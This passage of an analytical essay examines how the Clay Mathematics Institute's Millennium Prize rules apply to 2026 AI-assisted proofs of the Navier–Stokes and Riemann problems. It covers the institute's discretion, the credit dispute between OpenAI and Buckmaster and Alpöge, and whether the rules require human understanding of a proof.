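| The institute has "sole discretion" over all of this | Lawsuits and loopholes | Meeting every condition gives no right to be paid |
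| Deliberations stay secret for 50 years, unless the institute's boards agree to release them | Pressure on advisers, who may have to criticize colleagues | The solver cannot check for bias |
| The institute gives solvers no explanation | Endless arguments with people it has rejected | The solver cannot correct a misreading |
| The institute considers whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier | Rewarding only the person who took the last step | The solver may have to share the prize |
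| The institute may award nothing if it cannot settle correctness, credit or whether an award is appropriate | Having to choose between rivals on weak evidence | Somebody else's complaint may cost the solver everything |

A two-year wait lowers the present value of a $1 million prize only slightly, to about $925,000 at 4% interest, though journal review adds to the delay. Uncertainty lowers it more. In ARC's contest, an author showed Christiano that he had been looking at the wrong submission, but only because ARC had published its objection. A Millennium solver would have no such objection to answer.

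By Malcomson's reasoning, researchers should distrust this offer, because the institute itself decides whether a proof meets the threshold and saves $1 million by refusing to pay. But a refusal would be unusually conspicuous if mathematicians had spent two years lecturing on the proof and building on it. Doubts about payment probably deter few solvers anyway, since the problems were famous long before the prizes existed.

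A solver could sue in New Hampshire, under Delaware law. The solver would probably have to show bad faith, as with other sponsors that keep discretion over winners, and evidence of it would be hard to find because the deliberations are secret.

### Perelman's refusal

The institute has awarded only one of the seven prizes. In 2002 and 2003 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted papers online that proved the Poincaré conjecture, which gives a simple test for whether a three-dimensional space has the overall shape of a sphere. The institute awarded him the $1 million in March 2010, but he turned it down.

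Gazeta.ru's *Британский Перельман* (2018) quotes Perelman as saying that he disagreed with the organized mathematical community and found its decisions unfair. He also considered the American mathematician Richard Hamilton's contribution no smaller than his own. Hamilton had developed Ricci flow, the technique Perelman used to complete the proof.

A computer check of Perelman's papers could have confirmed each step, but it would not have settled this disagreement over how much credit belonged to Hamilton, who invented the method, and how much to Perelman, who made it work. The current rules let the institute share the award with someone who did earlier work, but do not require it to. Splitting the prize with Hamilton might have satisfied Perelman, but another solver might resent losing half of it.

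Perelman's papers never appeared in a refereed journal, so the institute has been flexible about publication before. Under the current rules, it may relax its conditions for journals if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. That advice should be easy to get for a proof that has passed a Lean check.

### Checking the Navier–Stokes proof against the official problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents. Converting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

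OpenAI's proof uses an outside force that acts on the fluid, the way gravity or a stirring spoon does. This sounded like an evasion to some people, so the wording of the problem matters. *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official version, asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
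|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating, like a tiled pattern | None | The same |
| C | Unbounded | Allowed if smooth | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
| D | Repeating | Allowed if smooth | The same |

OpenAI says that it proved C and D. In its construction the fluid starts at rest, which counts as a smooth starting flow. The force is smooth and the energy stays finite, as C requires, but the speed becomes infinite. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and the enormous terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity cancel almost exactly, so the force needed to balance them stays smooth. On the plain wording of the problem, this is a solution.

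However, C is not the opposite of A. The equations might have broken down only when an outside force acted on the fluid, which would make both statements true. After September, another mathematician could still have proved A and also met the official description. Scientific American calls forcing an "often-ignored piece" of the problem. Fefferman explained that he offered four statements to give solvers reasonable leeway while keeping the heart of the problem. Someone who thinks the unforced case is the heart of the problem could call C a loophole, and the institute has sole discretion over whether a proof has "satisfactorily answered" the official questions.

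The mathematician Terence Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) that on November 20, the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force. Their proof also has a computer-checkable version. Zero counts as a smooth force, so a flow in unbounded space that breaks down with no outside force both proves C and disproves A, which is more than OpenAI's proof does.

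The institute may have to choose between an earlier proof and a stronger one, since its rules do not promise the prize to the first proof. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the money. Strictly, nobody can claim it, and the institute could offer OpenAI the prize unasked, as it did with Perelman. But if OpenAI never sends its proof to a journal, the two-year waiting period will not start.

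A third problem, Yang–Mills, has only a partial solution. The prize requires a rigorous construction of a certain kind of quantum theory and a proof that the theory has a property called a mass gap. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced a construction in October 2026 and a group of experts assessed it in November, but the mass gap remains unproved. Partial solutions cannot win, so the construction earns nothing by itself. If somebody else proves the mass gap for OpenAI's construction, the institute will have to decide whether that proof depends crucially on OpenAI's work.

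### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on blowup for almost a year before OpenAI's announcement. Alpöge took part in a personal capacity. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on August 15, according to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Their result concerned the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Buckmaster published it hours before OpenAI's proof, under protest and with an apology for the state of the papers.

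OpenAI says it heard a rumor on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and that the rumor and the strength of its new model prompted it to try them all. It later realized that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and concentrated on the forced version only after hearing about his and Alpöge's work.

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI also used the work itself. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again whether it had trained the model on those sessions. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before publication. It said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models,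 but thought this unlikely.

The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI offered to share the credit. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports Buckmaster's claim that he could either publish his partial result a day before OpenAI published its full one or write a paper on OpenAI's solution without Alpöge as an author. He declined both. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports his claim that OpenAI twice asked him to drop Alpöge because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher involved, called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and denied asking for Alpöge's name to be removed. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognize the pair's priority, and it still credits them with being first on the forced Euler equations.

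OpenAI's best evidence is that its agents solved the Euler problem without a force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had used one. This difference makes it unlikely that OpenAI copied a finished argument. But even a rumor that a famous problem has been solved helps competitors, because they learn that the problem is worth a large effort, and comparing the proofs would not reveal that kind of help.

Fortnow observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly, and that Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it. The time-stamp shows that an author had a correct proof by a certain date, but not where the ideas came from.

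The institute's clause on earlier insights covers only those that solvers published before the solution, so drafts typed into Codex would not count. The institute could still divide the prize among "multiple solvers", or pay nobody if it cannot settle the attribution. A solver in Buckmaster's position therefore faces a version of Arrow's disclosure problem without entering a contest. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) calls it a core question of trust whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished work.

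### Who solves a problem when an AI system does much of the work?

Credit for the Riemann proof is less contested but no easier to assign. In the accompanying note, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and Claude later contributed several surprising and crucial steps. OpenAI named itself as the author of its Navier–Stokes paper, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper describes the proof as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models.

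As Port points out, the rules don't mention AI. They provide for an award to "one person" or to several solvers "or their heirs", so the drafters evidently had people in mind. The institute could treat Claude as a tool and pay Alpöge in full, as it presumably would if he had used a calculator. It could also include the people at Anthropic who built the model, or decide that no award is appropriate. The rules would allow any of these choices, and the choice among them doesn't depend on whether the proof is correct.

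The prize money matters little to the companies. Port cites an estimate that OpenAI used at least $10 million worth of computing and electricity on its Navier–Stokes effort, ten times the prize. The money matters more to a mathematician who might spend years on one of the remaining problems and now has to wonder whether an AI system will solve it first.

### The institute's position in December 2026

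Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) came three days after OpenAI's and described the problem as "apparently" settled. It did not suggest that the forced version would not count, and it called the evaluation "deliberately unhurried". The institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved" on November 22, according to unwire.hk. A day later, it listed both problems as "Active", according to MathWorld.

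According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to pay for the Riemann proof. In its most recent statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and predicted an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that formal verification was much less developed when it wrote the rules, but said that their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" remain valid.

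The 2018 rules require general acceptance and do not mention understanding. On one reading, mathematicians could meet that requirement by accepting the Riemann hypothesis because several independent programs have checked the proof, even if they cannot explain why the hypothesis is true. The December statement suggests that the institute will want more, and the rules give it the power to interpret them that way. This could add years to the wait. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the view of James Maynard, a leading number theorist, that no human yet fully understands the proof, and that no journal has published a complete account that people can read.

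There is a good case for the stricter reading. The institute says it chose the problems because solving them should lead to new methods and ideas, and mathematicians cannot use an idea they do not understand. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering. The case against it is that the institute promised money for a solution to a stated problem. If it adds a condition after somebody has published a correct solution, that is what economists call hold-up, even if its motives are good.

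The stricter reading would also make it harder to decide who deserves credit. Alpöge has said he presented the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, so other people will probably do some of the explaining. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft guide. If the institute pays only once mathematicians understand the proof, people like Rubinstein will have helped meet the condition. But its clause on sharing the prize covers only insights published before the solution, so the institute would again decide whether they receive anything.
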